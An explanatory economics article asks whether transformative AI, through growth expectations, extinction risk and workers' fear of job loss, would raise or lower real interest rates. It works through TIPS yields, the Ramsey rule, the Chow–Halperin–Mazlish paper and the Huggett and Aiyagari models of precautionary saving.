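# Could fear of AI job displacement push real interest rates down?

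## What sets the real interest rate, and why would AI move it?

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation, or roughly how much buying power a lender expects to gain from a loan. Economists usually mean the rate on a safe loan, such as a US government bond, which affects borrowing costs for households, firms and governments. Advanced AI could move the real rate, though economists disagree about the direction. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save, which pushes the rate up, while workers who fear that AI will take their incomes may save more, which pushes it down.

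### Reading the real rate off a bond

An ordinary bond pays a fixed number of dollars, but nobody knows in advance what inflation will be. A lender who earns 5 percent in a year when prices rise by 3 percent can buy only about 2 percent more at the end of it. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)* describes a government bond that removes most of this uncertainty. The principal of a TIPS, the sum the Treasury owes its holder, rises and falls with the consumer price index. Every six months the Treasury pays a fixed rate of interest on that adjusted sum.

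Suppose an investor buys a TIPS with a principal of $1,000 and a fixed rate of 2 percent. If prices rise by 3 percent, the principal becomes $1,030, and a year's interest on it comes to $20.60 instead of $20. Whatever inflation turns out to be, the investor earns about 2 percent a year on top of it. Investors also trade these bonds after the Treasury has issued them. A lower price gives a new buyer a higher real yield, and a high enough price makes the yield negative. The U.S. Treasury calculates a standard real yield for each maturity from market quotations that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York collects, and publishes the results as *Daily Treasury Real Yield Curve Rates*.

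EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026, ordinary ten-year Treasuries yielded 5.12 percent, while ten-year inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) had a real yield of 2.92 percent. The 2.20-point gap is the "breakeven" inflation rate, at which the two bonds would pay the same. It is only a rough guide to expected inflation, because holders of ordinary bonds also want compensation for the risk of unexpected inflation, and because TIPS are somewhat harder to sell quickly.

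Real yields rose during 2026. The ten-year yield on inflation-indexed Treasury bonds (TIPS) went from 2.18 percent in June to 2.78 percent in October, according to FRED's monthly series *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*. It stood at 2.91 percent on 2 December, according to EconoTimes's *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). *Is It Real?* (2026), economist Menzie Chinn's comparison of ordinary bonds and TIPS from late February, shows that most of the increase in ten-year yields came from the real yield. Rising inflation fears would instead have widened the gap between the two bonds' yields.

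### The price that balances saving and borrowing

Households want to hold wealth, firms need funds for machines, buildings and software, and governments need funds to cover deficits. The real interest rate is the rate at which the wealth households want to hold matches the funds firms and governments need. When it rises, households want to hold more wealth, and firms drop projects that are no longer profitable.

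Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r*?*, quantified this for the advanced economies as a group. In a model calibrated to 1970, a rise of one percentage point in the real rate increases the wealth households want to hold by about 12 percent and cuts the amount firms and governments absorb by about 13 percent. A one-point rise therefore closes a gap of about 25 percent between the two. Total wealth in 1970 was about 320 percent of GDP, so if governments borrow an extra 50 percent of a year's GDP, the demand for funds rises by roughly 16 percent, and the real rate has to rise by about 0.6 percentage points to close the gap. The full model gives a larger rise because the borrowing also reduces what households save.

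Real interest rates in advanced economies fell for decades from the 1980s. Rachel attributes much of the decline to slower growth, ageing populations and a rising premium on risky assets. Long-term real rates have risen sharply since the post-pandemic inflation, and it is again unclear where they will settle.

The return on capital, which owners of machines, software and firms earn, is normally higher than the safe rate because those owners can lose money. In Rachel's 1970 economy, the safe rate is 5.3 percent and the return on capital is 8.3 percent. In the long-run state that the model reaches around 2050, they are zero and 4.5 percent, so the gap widens from 3 points to 4.5. Rachel takes this widening from outside estimates and does not explain it, but the figures show that the two returns need not move together. With AI, machines could become more profitable while the yield on government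 bonds stays the same or falls. The gap is closely related to the equity premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe bonds.

### Short rates, long rates and the neutral rate

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, steers the shortest interest rates, but it can choose the real rate only for a while. If it holds the rate too low, spending outruns what the economy can produce and inflation rises. If it holds the rate too high, people lose their jobs. The rate in between is the neutral rate, or r*. The New York Fed's *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* defines it as the real short-term rate that would prevail with the economy at full strength and inflation stable. The St. Louis Fed's *Comparing the FOMC’s Estimate of R-Star with Alternative Estimates* (2026) adds a second definition, the rate that equates saving with investment, which is the balance Rachel describes.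 AI would move the neutral rate first, and the central bank would have to follow.

Nobody can observe the neutral rate, and estimates of it vary widely. Six estimates that the St. Louis Fed compared for the last quarter of 2025 ranged from just under 1 percent to just over 3 percent. The San Francisco Fed's *Assessing a Medium-Run Natural Rate of Interest* (2026) puts it at about 1.5 percent. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve's rate was 3.5 to 3.75 percent and inflation was near 3 percent, so the real short rate was 0.5 to 0.75 percent, about a percentage point below that estimate. With this much uncertainty, a half-point effect of AI on the neutral rate would be hard to detect.

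Someone who wants to lend for ten years can buy a ten-year bond, or buy a one-year bond and replace it nine times. The ten-year yield should therefore be close to the average of the short rates that investors expect over the decade. But the price of a long bond drops if rates turn out higher than expected, and investors usually want extra yield for taking that risk, which is called the term premium. *Treasury Term Premia* (Adrian, Crump and colleagues, 2014) splits Treasury yields into these two parts, going back to 1961.

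On 23 October 2026 the Treasury paid a little over 4 percent on one-year loans and just under 5 percent on ten-year loans, according to Marketplace's *Treasury interest rates are up because they're looking risky* (2026). One estimate of the ten-year term premium had risen in a year from about half a point to about a full point. If that estimate is right, investors expected short rates to average a little under 4 percent over the decade, and the remaining point compensated them for risk. Analysts and economists interviewed by Marketplace traced the higher premium to heavy government borrowing, war in the Middle East and a Federal Reserve that had become less open about its plans, none of which has to do with growth.

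The split depends on which model one uses, though. Tom Lawler, a housing economist whose analysis McBride (2026) published as *Lawler*, compared three widely used models. In two of them, almost all of the rise in ten-year yields between the end of 2025 and mid-October 2026 came from higher expected short rates, while in the third, a little under half came from the term premium. Breakeven inflation had hardly moved, so Lawler concluded that investors had raised their expectations of future real rates. He also noted that the rise began at about the time borrowing for AI construction took off. The timing alone doesn't show that the borrowing caused the rise, but it suggests that AI could push up bond yields through borrowing even if investors don't expect a boom.

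### Why expected growth raises the rate

The link between growth and the real rate starts with a person's choice between spending and saving. Suppose a saver can buy a restaurant meal now, or lend the money at the real rate r and buy slightly more than one meal next year. If lending is the better option, she should lend more. As she does, she has less to spend today and more next year, so each further loan becomes less attractive. She stops when spending a little more now is worth the same to her as saving that money and spending it later. This condition is the Euler equation.

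The value of next year's meal depends on two things. One is impatience: people tend to prefer a pleasure now to the same pleasure later, and economists write the yearly discount as ρ. The other is how rich she expects to be, since an extra meal is worth less to someone who already eats out every week. In the standard formula the value of one more unit of consumption c is c to the power of −γ. The number γ, called risk aversion, sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as consumption rises. If consumption grows at the rate g, the Euler equation becomes

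1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ

and for small numbers this is very nearly

r ≈ ρ + γg.

The real interest rate equals impatience plus the product of risk aversion and expected growth. Economists often call this the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey, who published the underlying analysis in 1928.

A single saver takes r as given and adjusts her spending to it, but in a whole economy r adjusts to people's spending plans. People cannot all spend next year's income now, because next year's goods do not exist yet. When people expect to be richer, many want to borrow or save less and few want to lend, so the rate rises until they are content to wait. *Dynamic Financial Analysis (DFA) of General Insurers under Climate Change* (2025) uses the rule to project interest rates for insurance companies and gives the same explanation, that better income prospects weaken the motive to save today and so push the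 rate up.

Climate economists use the rule to decide how much weight future damage should get, and they have had to choose numbers for it. One calibration, which *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) reports, aims at a near-term rate of 2 percent with ρ = 0.20 percent and γ = 1.24. Together these imply that consumption per person grows by about 1.45 percent a year:

0.20 + 1.24 × 1.45 ≈ 2.0.

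If expected growth doubles to 2.9 percent and nothing else changes, the rule gives a real rate of 0.20 + 1.24 × 2.9, or about 3.8 percent, a rise of 1.8 points. The size of the rise depends on γ. Rachel's model uses a value for people's willingness to shift spending over time that corresponds to γ = 2, which would make the rise 2.9 points. A ten-year yield averages ten years of short rates, so growth that investors expect only in the eighth year affects the yield today.

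The rule describes an economy with one average household, no uncertainty and no limits on borrowing. Real households face risks they cannot insure against, and the extra saving this causes, called precautionary saving, pushes the interest rate below the rate the rule gives. The rule's g is also specifically the consumption growth of the people whose saving sets the price of bonds. National consumption growth would be a poor measure of g if most of the gains from AI went to people who hold few bonds, or if the people who hold many expected to lose their salaries.

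### What counts as transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky proposed the best-known definition of transformative AI in a 2016 post for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* quotes it as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This defines the term by the AI's effects and leaves open what the systems can do. Economists often prefer to define it by ability. Caleb Maresca of New York University uses it for AI that could automate most human labour, in an abstract that Marginal Revolution reprinted as *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

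Both usages are common, and either kind of system counts as transformative here. The two usually go together but affect interest rates differently. A change on the scale of the industrial revolution would mean a large g in the rule, while automating most labour would threaten the wages that most households live on. An AI that cured diseases and sped up research but left most jobs alone would mainly raise g, and one that replaced office workers at only slightly lower cost would mainly threaten wages. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes using market prices to forecast when the technology will arrive, and its argument relies on growth and extinction risk, not lost wages.

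AI could therefore affect the real rate in at least four ways. Faster expected growth raises it because people save less. Investment in data centres, chips and power plants raises it because firms compete for the same savings, and government debt also raises it if AI leads states to borrow more. The risk of uninsured job loss lowers it because worried workers save more. Rachel notes that in standard models, uninsured income risk already lowers the real rate by one to two percentage points, even without AI. Rachel's own AI scenario raises the neutral rate by about one percentage point over several years, but it omits this downward force because workers in the model don't save against job loss.

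## Why do standard models say that AI should raise real rates?

In standard models, AI raises real rates because it could make future money worth less to people saving today. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2023 and turned it into an academic paper later that year. They consider two kinds of transformative AI. "Aligned" AI pursues human goals and lifts world growth above 30 percent a year, while "unaligned" AI kills everyone. Either prospect gives people less reason to save, so long-term real rates should be high if investors expect one of them soon. Those rates were low, so they concluded that investors did not expect either kind of AI soon.

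### Why saving loses its point

For aligned AI, the argument is the growth-expectations effect applied to very fast growth. Chow and colleagues set impatience at 1 percent and γ at 1, so an economy that grows by 2 percent a year has a real rate of 3 percent. At 30 percent growth, the real rate is 31 percent. The highest real rate in their data is below 5 percent.

Extinction works through a different part of the formula. Suppose a borrower believes that humanity has a 50 percent chance of dying out next year, and that otherwise her income will stay the same. If the real rate is zero, she can borrow $10 and will repay it only if she is alive, so on average the loan costs her $5. She should keep borrowing unless the rate reaches 100 percent, when a repayment of $20 with a one-in-two chance costs her $10 on average. If s is the chance of surviving the year, the Euler equation becomes

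1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ / s.

A 1 percent yearly risk of extinction therefore adds about one percentage point to the real rate.

People may not behave this way. Someone who fears the end of the world may still plan for the futures in which it doesn't come, since her savings matter only in those. The formula allows for this, but it gives those futures less weight relative to a dollar spent now. The best evidence that people weigh the future this way comes from studies of individuals. Chow and colleagues cite a study of Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on schooling after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives. Another study found that people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. There is very little evidence for whole economies.

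The argument also assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone. The risk of a disaster that ruins people but leaves them alive gives them a reason to hold safe bonds, and economists generally think such risks lower real rates.

Bonds have one advantage over shares as a gauge of these beliefs, because in the simple model growth and extinction both push the real rate up. Share prices could move either way, since extinction would make shares worthless, while faster growth would raise both company profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them.

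### From arrival dates to interest rates

Investors don't know when transformative AI will arrive, or whether it will, so Chow and colleagues put probabilities into the model. Their baseline economy grows by 1.8 percent a year until the technology arrives. The chance of arrival is 2 percent a year until 2030, 3 percent through 2036 and 4 percent through 2052. They smoothed these numbers from a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who extrapolated trends in computing power. When the technology arrives, there is a 15 percent chance that humanity dies out. Otherwise, growth jumps to 30 percent.

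In this economy, a thirty-year bond has a real rate of 5.9 percent, against 2.8 percent if transformative AI never comes. The 2.8 percent is too high, since the actual American rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. Simple models usually predict rates that are too high, partly because they leave out precautionary saving, so the three-point difference is more informative than either level. The size of the rise depends heavily on how soon the technology is likely to come.

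| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Average chance per year | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | about 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | about 1.1% | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (baseline) | about 3% | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | about 7% | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | about 13% | 13.0 points |

In every row, the rate rises by roughly the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives. Twenty years of 30 percent growth multiply consumption by 190, and at γ = 1 an extra dollar is then worth 1/190 of what it was before. A bond that pays out in that future is worth almost nothing to a saver, and one that pays out after extinction is worth nothing. She therefore values the bond almost entirely for futures in which transformative AI has not arrived, and those become a little less likely with each year she waits. So she demands about the same extra yield as she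 would for an equal yearly risk of default.

This also explains why the thirty-year rate in the model depends little on whether AI causes extinction. Raising the chance of extinction on AI's arrival from zero to 100 percent raises the rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent.

Even a modest chance of a bad outcome can lower the rate, though. When Chow and colleagues add a 20 percent chance that the economy stops growing by 2053, the rise in the real rate shrinks from about 3 percentage points in their baseline to 2.1. Their result depends on an extra dollar being worth almost nothing to people after transformative AI arrives. A worker who expects AI to take her wages would value a dollar more after it arrives than today, and she would want to buy the bond.

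They had two answers to this worry about inequality. First, investors influence prices roughly in proportion to their wealth, so even if only a small elite gets rich, its wish to spend early will dominate. This depends on whether the people who get rich are also the people whose choices set the price of bonds. Second, they argued that growth of 30 percent could not happen without benefits across the whole economy. This is more of an assumption than a finding, since output can grow very fast while wages fall.

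### What the low rates seemed to show

When Chow and colleagues wrote, long-term real rates had recently been very low. The American thirty-year real rate averaged 0.7 percent over 2022, and in autumn 2021 the British government sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond with a real yield of minus 2.4 percent. By Chow and colleagues' calculations, investors were giving very little weight to transformative AI within ten years. If real rates should have been three points higher, privately held Treasuries were overpriced by about $2 trillion, and by their more cautious estimate, investors could have made at least $1 trillion by betting against them.

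Rates have risen a lot since then. Halperin discussed why in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast interview recorded on 31 March 2026. The thirty-year real rate was 2.75 percent that day, which he called the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms. He attributed the rise of three or four points from the pandemic low mostly to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. He thought investors were still not pricing in AI progress as fast as people in San Francisco expect. He found it plausible that the next few years would resemble the late 1990s, with a strong economy and fast revenue growth at AI companies, and that a radical acceleration would come perhaps twenty years later, once machines can do nearly all human work.

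Halperin thought interest rates could rule out growth of 30 percent, or even 10 percent, because it would raise them unmistakably. Growth of 5 percent would be astonishing by American standards, but he thought it would be hard to detect from interest rates because so much else affects them, including the AI industry's own borrowing. Meta had just issued a bond of about $27 billion, which he understood to be the largest investment-grade bond ever, and he thought this kind of demand for borrowing was probably already raising rates.

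### Do real rates follow expected growth?

All this assumes that real rates rise when people expect faster growth. Several earlier studies cast doubt on that assumption by finding a weak or even negative link between growth and real rates. Chow and colleagues blame the way those studies measured real rates. Most took the yield on an ordinary bond and subtracted a forecast of inflation based on past inflation, which is very inaccurate when inflation is changing fast. In September 2023 such a method would have put expected American inflation at 3.7 percent, while professional forecasters expected 2.7 percent. Short-term rates cause another problem, because a central bank slows the economy when it raises them. Over a year or two, high rates therefore go with weak growth, even if the long-run link is positive.

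Their own test uses ten-year rates. They collected yields on inflation-linked bonds where governments sell them. For a much larger group of countries, they took ordinary bond yields and subtracted expected inflation over ten years, using forecasts that the firm Consensus Economics collected in 89 countries. They also subtracted an estimate of each government's default risk. Then they compared these real rates with forecasters' growth expectations for the same decade.

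When real rates were measured with inflation-linked bonds, an extra point of expected consumption growth went with a real rate 0.65 points higher, and an extra point of expected GDP growth with one 0.60 points higher. With ordinary bonds, both figures were 0.19. The paper's preferred regressions compare changes with changes, which removes fixed differences between countries. Their coefficients range from about 0.2 to 1 and average 0.53. If each country behaved like the single household in the Ramsey rule, the coefficient would equal γ, so these estimates suggest a γ of about half the value in the paper's calibration.

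With a coefficient of 0.53, a jump in expected growth from 2 to 30 percent would still add about 15 percentage points to the real rate. A rise from 2 to 5 percent would add only 1.6 points, less than half of what Halperin attributed to the exit from the pandemic. This small effect supports his view that 5 percent growth would be hard to detect.

The evidence is weaker than the coefficients suggest. Expected growth accounts for 21 to 27 percent of the variation in the inflation-linked sample, about 1 percent in the larger sample, and no more than 10 percent in any of the regressions on changes. To avoid noisy outliers, Chow and colleagues dropped every observation in which expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys. The signs stay the same when they put those observations back, but the test is most informative about small changes in outlook, and transformative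 AI would be a very large one. The correlation also doesn't show that growth expectations cause high rates. In their 2023 draft, they planned a causal test using announcements of valuable patents but had not finished it.

### What the newer versions concede

The paper has since changed its title. Climateer Invest's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025) reprints the abstract of a December 2024 version, which still claims that either growth or extinction would predict a large increase in long-term real rates. A 2026 version followed. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, cite the paper both for that claim and for an important exception. If AI makes people less certain about their future consumption, they may save more as a precaution, and real rates may fall. Andrews and Farboodi describe the paper's evidence on growth and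 real rates as a positive correlation, a weaker claim than the 2024 abstract's "cause".

The exception was already in the algebra of 2023. If yearly consumption growth varies around its average g with variance v, the rule becomes

r ≈ ρ + γg − ½γ²v.

People dislike a bad year more than they enjoy an equally good one, so they save against the bad one, and the last term is the amount this lowers the rate. In normal times, with γ = 2 and a standard deviation of growth of 2 percentage points, it is less than a tenth of a point. If AI raises average growth by 2 points, the rate rises by 4 points. For uncertainty to cancel that, the standard deviation would have to rise to about 14 points, so that in a typical year the whole country might be 14 percent richer or poorer than it expected. Ordinary doubts about how useful AI will be are much smaller than that.

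Chow and colleagues also consider the case where people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours'. Growth that raises everyone's consumption equally would then leave the value of an extra dollar unchanged, so it would not change the interest rate. Few economists think people are that competitive, but even a partial concern for relative consumption would weaken the effect of growth on rates.

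Growth also brings goods that nobody could buy before, which raises a harder problem. The economics writer Nicholas Decker discussed it in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025). Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. If AI greatly improves what people can buy while prices stay the same, a dollar will bring more enjoyment in the future than it does now. People would then want to save more, and falling interest rates could be the sign that powerful AI is coming. The 2023 draft had already allowed for a milder version of this argument, based on work by the economist Philip Trammell. New goods could keep the value of extra consumption high forever, in which case expected growth would not move the real rate, though expected extinction still would.

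One reply in the online discussion that followed was that, historically, new goods have slowed the fall in the value of extra consumption but haven't reversed it, so most investors who expected AI to make them much richer would probably expect each further dollar to matter less to them. The best case for Decker's side is longer life, since a person who could buy another healthy century might value money very highly. But that depends a lot on what the first extra century costs, how much more the second one costs, and how far ahead people care to look. On this view, low rates are still evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon, but nobody can work out an exact probability from them. The reply seems right for most of what people buy, although its historical evidence comes from economies growing at a few percent a year.

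### A boom that hardly moves the safe rate

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, find that economy-wide uncertainty removes most of the rise in real rates. They start with company spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and forecast about $755 billion for 2026. With an estimate for 2027, the four-year total is about $2.45 trillion. For that investment to break even, the AI sector's productivity must have jumped by a factor of about 2.7.

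In the model, further jumps of the same size then happen at random. The chance of a jump is 50 percent in each of two years around 2029 and about 4 percent a year after that. The two 50 percent chances give a range of outcomes as wide as the industry's forecasts. By 2030, AI has added between 5 and 58 percent to GDP, depending on how many jumps occur. The AI sector's expected long-run growth rate is about 7 percent a year, and the whole economy's growth approaches that rate as the sector comes to make up most of it.

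The 7 percent comes more from share prices than from the investment figures. Dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were about 1 percent of share prices in May 2026. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require a real return of about 8 percent, made up of a 2.7 percent yield on inflation-linked bonds and a 5 percent equity premium, so dividends have to grow by about 7 percent a year to provide the rest. A 4 percent yearly chance of a jump by a factor of 2.7 gives about that growth. The estimate moves one for one with the equity premium, so at the same share prices, a 3 percent premium would have implied growth of less than 5 percent.

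The safe rate rises much less than one might expect in such an economy. In their model, with risk aversion of 3, it goes from 3.63 percent without AI to 4.16 percent once the AI sector is almost the entire economy. The equity premium goes from 0.4 to 3.5 percent.

In this economy, 96 years out of 100 have no boom, and in the other four consumption jumps by about 93 percent. (The rest of the factor of 2.7 arrives later, when firms have added machines.) That averages an extra 3.7 percent a year, which would raise the safe rate by about 3.7 points if it came steadily. But a safe bond pays the same in both kinds of year, and the saver values the payment much less in a boom year, when she has just become nearly twice as rich. With risk aversion of 3, a dollar in a boom year is worth only about 14 percent as much to her as a dollar in an ordinary year. She therefore prices the bond as if the chance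 of a boom were about 0.6 percent instead of 4 percent, and the safe rate rises by about half a point (0.6 percent of 93 percent).

The size of the rise depends heavily on risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 1, the boom counts as a 2 percent chance and the safe rate rises from 3.90 to 5.85 percent. At 6, the rate rises by less than a tenth of a point. In the plain Ramsey rule, raising γ would instead make the effect of growth larger, because γ sets both risk aversion and the wish to smooth consumption over time. Wachter and Wachter hold the wish to smooth fixed and vary only risk aversion.

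Their model also helps to explain why Chow and colleagues' estimates are so large. With risk aversion of 1, the two models have the same preferences, yet a 4 percent yearly chance of transformative AI would raise the real rate by about 4 points in Chow and colleagues' model and by only 2 in this one. The effects differ because Chow and colleagues assume growth of 30 percent a year, which soon makes an extra dollar nearly worthless, whereas the single boom in this model only halves its value.

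The yield investors see might rise by less than half a percentage point. Faster growth would shrink government debt relative to the economy and make default less likely. Wachter and Wachter calculate that if AI added 2 percentage points to growth, American debt would fall over thirty years from about 120 percent of GDP to about 65 percent, other things equal, which could take 20 to 40 basis points off the rise in the yield.

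These figures are all based on spending, which reflects what managers believe about AI rather than what AI can do. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter compare the possible error to that of telecoms companies, which laid fibre-optic cables in the late 1990s for customers who never came. If the managers are wrong, both the boom and its effect on interest rates will be smaller.

Their economy also has only one household, and wages adjust without friction, so when AI booms everyone gets richer together. The remaining risk is that the boom may not come. Chow and colleagues did look at economies in which people face risks to their own incomes that they cannot insure. In the simplest case the rule becomes

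r ≈ ρ + γg − φ,

where φ measures how much the household most eager to save fears for its income. They conclude that growth still raises the rate by the usual amount, since φ lowers its level and leaves the slope alone. That holds only if φ stays put when g rises. If the same machines that raise growth also put people's wages at risk, φ rises along with g, and the rule alone no longer settles which way the rate moves.

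## How does a risk that cannot be insured lower the interest rate?

A two-year example shows where the φ in that rule comes from. Suppose a translator earns $60,000 this year. Next year, AI may make her more productive and raise her income to $90,000, or take most of her clients and cut it to $30,000. She thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so on average she still expects $60,000. For simplicity, assume that she isn't impatient, that savings earn no interest and that only these two years matter.

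If she were sure of earning $60,000 next year, she would save nothing. The gamble makes her save, which is called precautionary saving. At γ = 1, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to her spending. If that dollar is worth 1 to her when she spends $60,000, it is worth 2 when she spends $30,000 and two thirds when she spends $90,000. The average over the two outcomes is 1.33, so a dollar kept for next year is worth a third more to her than a dollar spent now. She saves until the two are equal, at about $6,700. At γ = 2, she saves about $8,900.

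A worker saves more in response to risk only if the value of an extra dollar rises faster and faster as she gets poorer, so that a loss raises it by more than an equal gain lowers it. Mathematically, the marginal value of consumption must be convex. Disliking risk is not enough. Suppose she were equally likely to lose or gain $30,000, and that the loss would raise the value of an extra dollar by half while the gain would lower it by half. The average value would be unchanged, so she would save nothing extra, though she would still pay to avoid the gamble. Economists call the tendency to save that results from convexity prudence, and the standard formula for marginal value, c to the power of −γ, where c is consumption, implies it for every positive γ.

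A thousand translators facing independent risks could remove the problem by pooling their incomes. Each would get about $60,000, and none would need to save. But private insurers don't sell policies against the loss of an occupation. An insurer could hardly tell whether a translator lost work because of AI or because they stopped trying, and if AI took over translation, most of the claims would arrive at once.

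Uninsured risk matters because one household's consumption varies far more than a whole country's. The earlier formula for uncertain growth gave a reduction in the interest rate of less than a tenth of a percentage point for a whole country. If a single household's consumption growth has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the same formula with γ = 2 gives a reduction of 2 points.

### Saving against a loss that is certain

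Someone who fears AI may also expect to earn less. If the translator knew that her income would fall to $30,000, she would save $15,000 and spend $45,000 in both years. This follows from the Ramsey rule with a negative growth rate for her own consumption, so it doesn't require prudence. Most workers who worry about AI probably face both a lower expected income and risk, such as an even chance of keeping $60,000 or falling to $30,000.

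| Next year's income | Saving at γ = 1 | Saving at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 for certain | $0 | $0 |
| $90,000 or $30,000, equally likely | $6,700 | $8,900 |
| $45,000 for certain | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| $60,000 or $30,000, equally likely | $9,600 | $10,400 |
| $30,000 for certain | $15,000 | $15,000 |

In the mixed case her expected income is $45,000, so she saves $7,500 for the expected fall. The rest of her saving, $2,100 at γ = 1 or $2,900 at γ = 2, is precautionary. With a fair insurance policy that guaranteed her $45,000, she would still save the $7,500 but not the precautionary amount.

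The translator's saving against an expected loss is partly offset elsewhere in the economy if her lost wages go to somebody who expects to get richer, because that person has a reason to save less. Precautionary saving has no such offset, because everyone who faces the gamble saves beforehand, including those who turn out to win.

### An economy with nothing to hold but loans

Huggett's 1990 working paper, *The Risk-Free Rate in Heterogeneous-Agent, Incomplete-Insurance Economies* (final journal version 1993), asked why the real safe rate had averaged less than 1 percent over the preceding century, when models with one average household predicted a much higher rate. Huggett's model economy has a very large number of households and no machines, government or growth. Each household earns 1 unit per two-month period when working and 0.1 when out of work. A working household has a 7.5 percent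 chance of losing its work each period, and one out of work has a 50 percent chance of finding some. A spell without work lasts about 17 weeks on average, and a household's yearly earnings have a standard deviation of about 20 percent.

Households can protect themselves only by lending to one another in good times and borrowing in bad times, up to a credit limit. In each period, a household chooses how much of its income and balance to spend and how much to carry forward. Because every loan has a borrower, the balances must sum to zero, and the interest rate adjusts until they do.

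With full insurance, the rate would equal the rate of impatience, about 4 percent a year. If the rate started there without insurance, most households would want a cushion of savings and few would want to be deep in debt, so households in total would want to hold more savings than debt. The rate has to fall until enough households decide that a cushion isn't worth holding and enough others decide to borrow. How far it falls depends mainly on the credit limit.

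| Credit limit, in months of average income | Real rate at γ = 1.5 | Real rate at γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| about 4½ | −7.4% | −23% |
| about 9 | 1.2% | −4.5% |
| about 14 | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| about 18 | 3.5% | 2.4% |

A tight borrowing limit lowers the interest rate in two ways. Households that can't count on a loan want more savings of their own, and those that would like to borrow can't borrow as much as savers want to lend. In the most extreme case, savers accept losing almost a quarter of their money each year. With a limit of 18 months' income and γ = 1.5, however, the rate is only about half a point below the full-insurance rate. Huggett acknowledged that the effect was not dramatic at every limit and wanted a theory of where the limits come from.

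### Adding machines

In a real economy, people can also hold wealth that nobody else owes them, such as shares in factories. Aiyagari (1993), in *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Risk and Aggregate Saving*, put Huggett's kind of household into an economy with firms, which need machines and pay households for the use of them. The household's budget, in the notation of QuantEcon's *The Aiyagari Model with Endogenous Grid Method*, an online lecture, is

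c + a′ ≤ wz + (1 + r)a, with a′ ≥ −B.

Here a is the wealth the household starts the year with, a′ is what it carries into the next year, w is the wage, z is its luck at work and B is the most it can borrow. It chooses a′ to satisfy the Euler equation, which now contains an average (E) over next year's possible luck:

c^(−γ) = (1 + r)/(1 + ρ) × E[c′^(−γ)].

A household at its borrowing limit is the exception. It would like to spend more now, but nobody will lend to it.

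The borrowing limit depends on the lowest income a household could earn. In *Notes on Aiyagari (1994)*, a set of university course notes, the limit is the smaller of a fixed cap and the lowest possible wage income divided by the interest rate. A household that owed more than the second amount could not even pay the interest if it were stuck on its lowest income. At a rate of 4 percent, someone who could always earn at least $20,000 could owe up to $500,000. If AI could cut that minimum to $5,000, she could safely owe at most $125,000, and if it could cut her income to zero, she could safely owe nothing. Displacement risk could therefore reduce borrowing even if banks did not change their rules.

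The average wealth households want to hold in the long run rises with the interest rate. When the rate is far below their rate of impatience, the return on saving falls well short of compensating them for delaying consumption, so they keep only a small cushion. As the rate rises, the shortfall shrinks and they hold more.

At r = ρ, the two rates in the Euler equation cancel, so the value of an extra dollar must be the same next year, on average, as it is now. Because the marginal value is convex, households must plan to spend more next year, on average, than this year. The translator did this at γ = 1, spending about $53,300 in the first year and $66,700 on average in the second. A household that makes such a plan every year must keep building up wealth forever. The lecture slides *Aiyagari Paper* (Madanizadeh, 2019) state that desired assets go to infinity as the interest rate approaches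 the rate of impatience.

Firms' demand for machines has no such explosion. A firm adds machines until the last one earns just enough to cover the interest rate and its own wear, δ. Aiyagari assumed that machines receive 36 percent of national income and that 8 percent of them wear out each year, so the stock of machines, measured in years of output, is

K/Y = 0.36 / (r + 0.08).

At a rate of 4 percent, firms want machines worth three years of output. At 2 percent they want 3.6 years' worth.

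The real interest rate settles where the amount of capital households want to own equals the amount firms want to use. This equilibrium rate must be below ρ, because at ρ households would want unlimited wealth, while firms would want capital worth only about three years of output. In a growing economy, the full-insurance rate would be ρ + γg, and φ is the gap between that rate and the equilibrium rate.

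In Aiyagari's model, capital is as safe as bonds because households' good and bad luck cancel out, so total output never changes. The safe rate therefore equals the return on capital, and precautionary saving lowers both while adding to the capital stock. Where shares are riskier than bonds, worried savers may prefer bonds, and the safe rate could then fall by more than the return on capital.

### How large the effect is

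Aiyagari found that uninsured risk has a small effect at ordinary levels of risk, raising the share of output that the economy saves by less than 3 percentage points at plausible settings. The journal version, *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Risk and Aggregate Saving* (1994), gives a rise of 7 to 14 points when earnings vary a lot and shocks to them last a long time.

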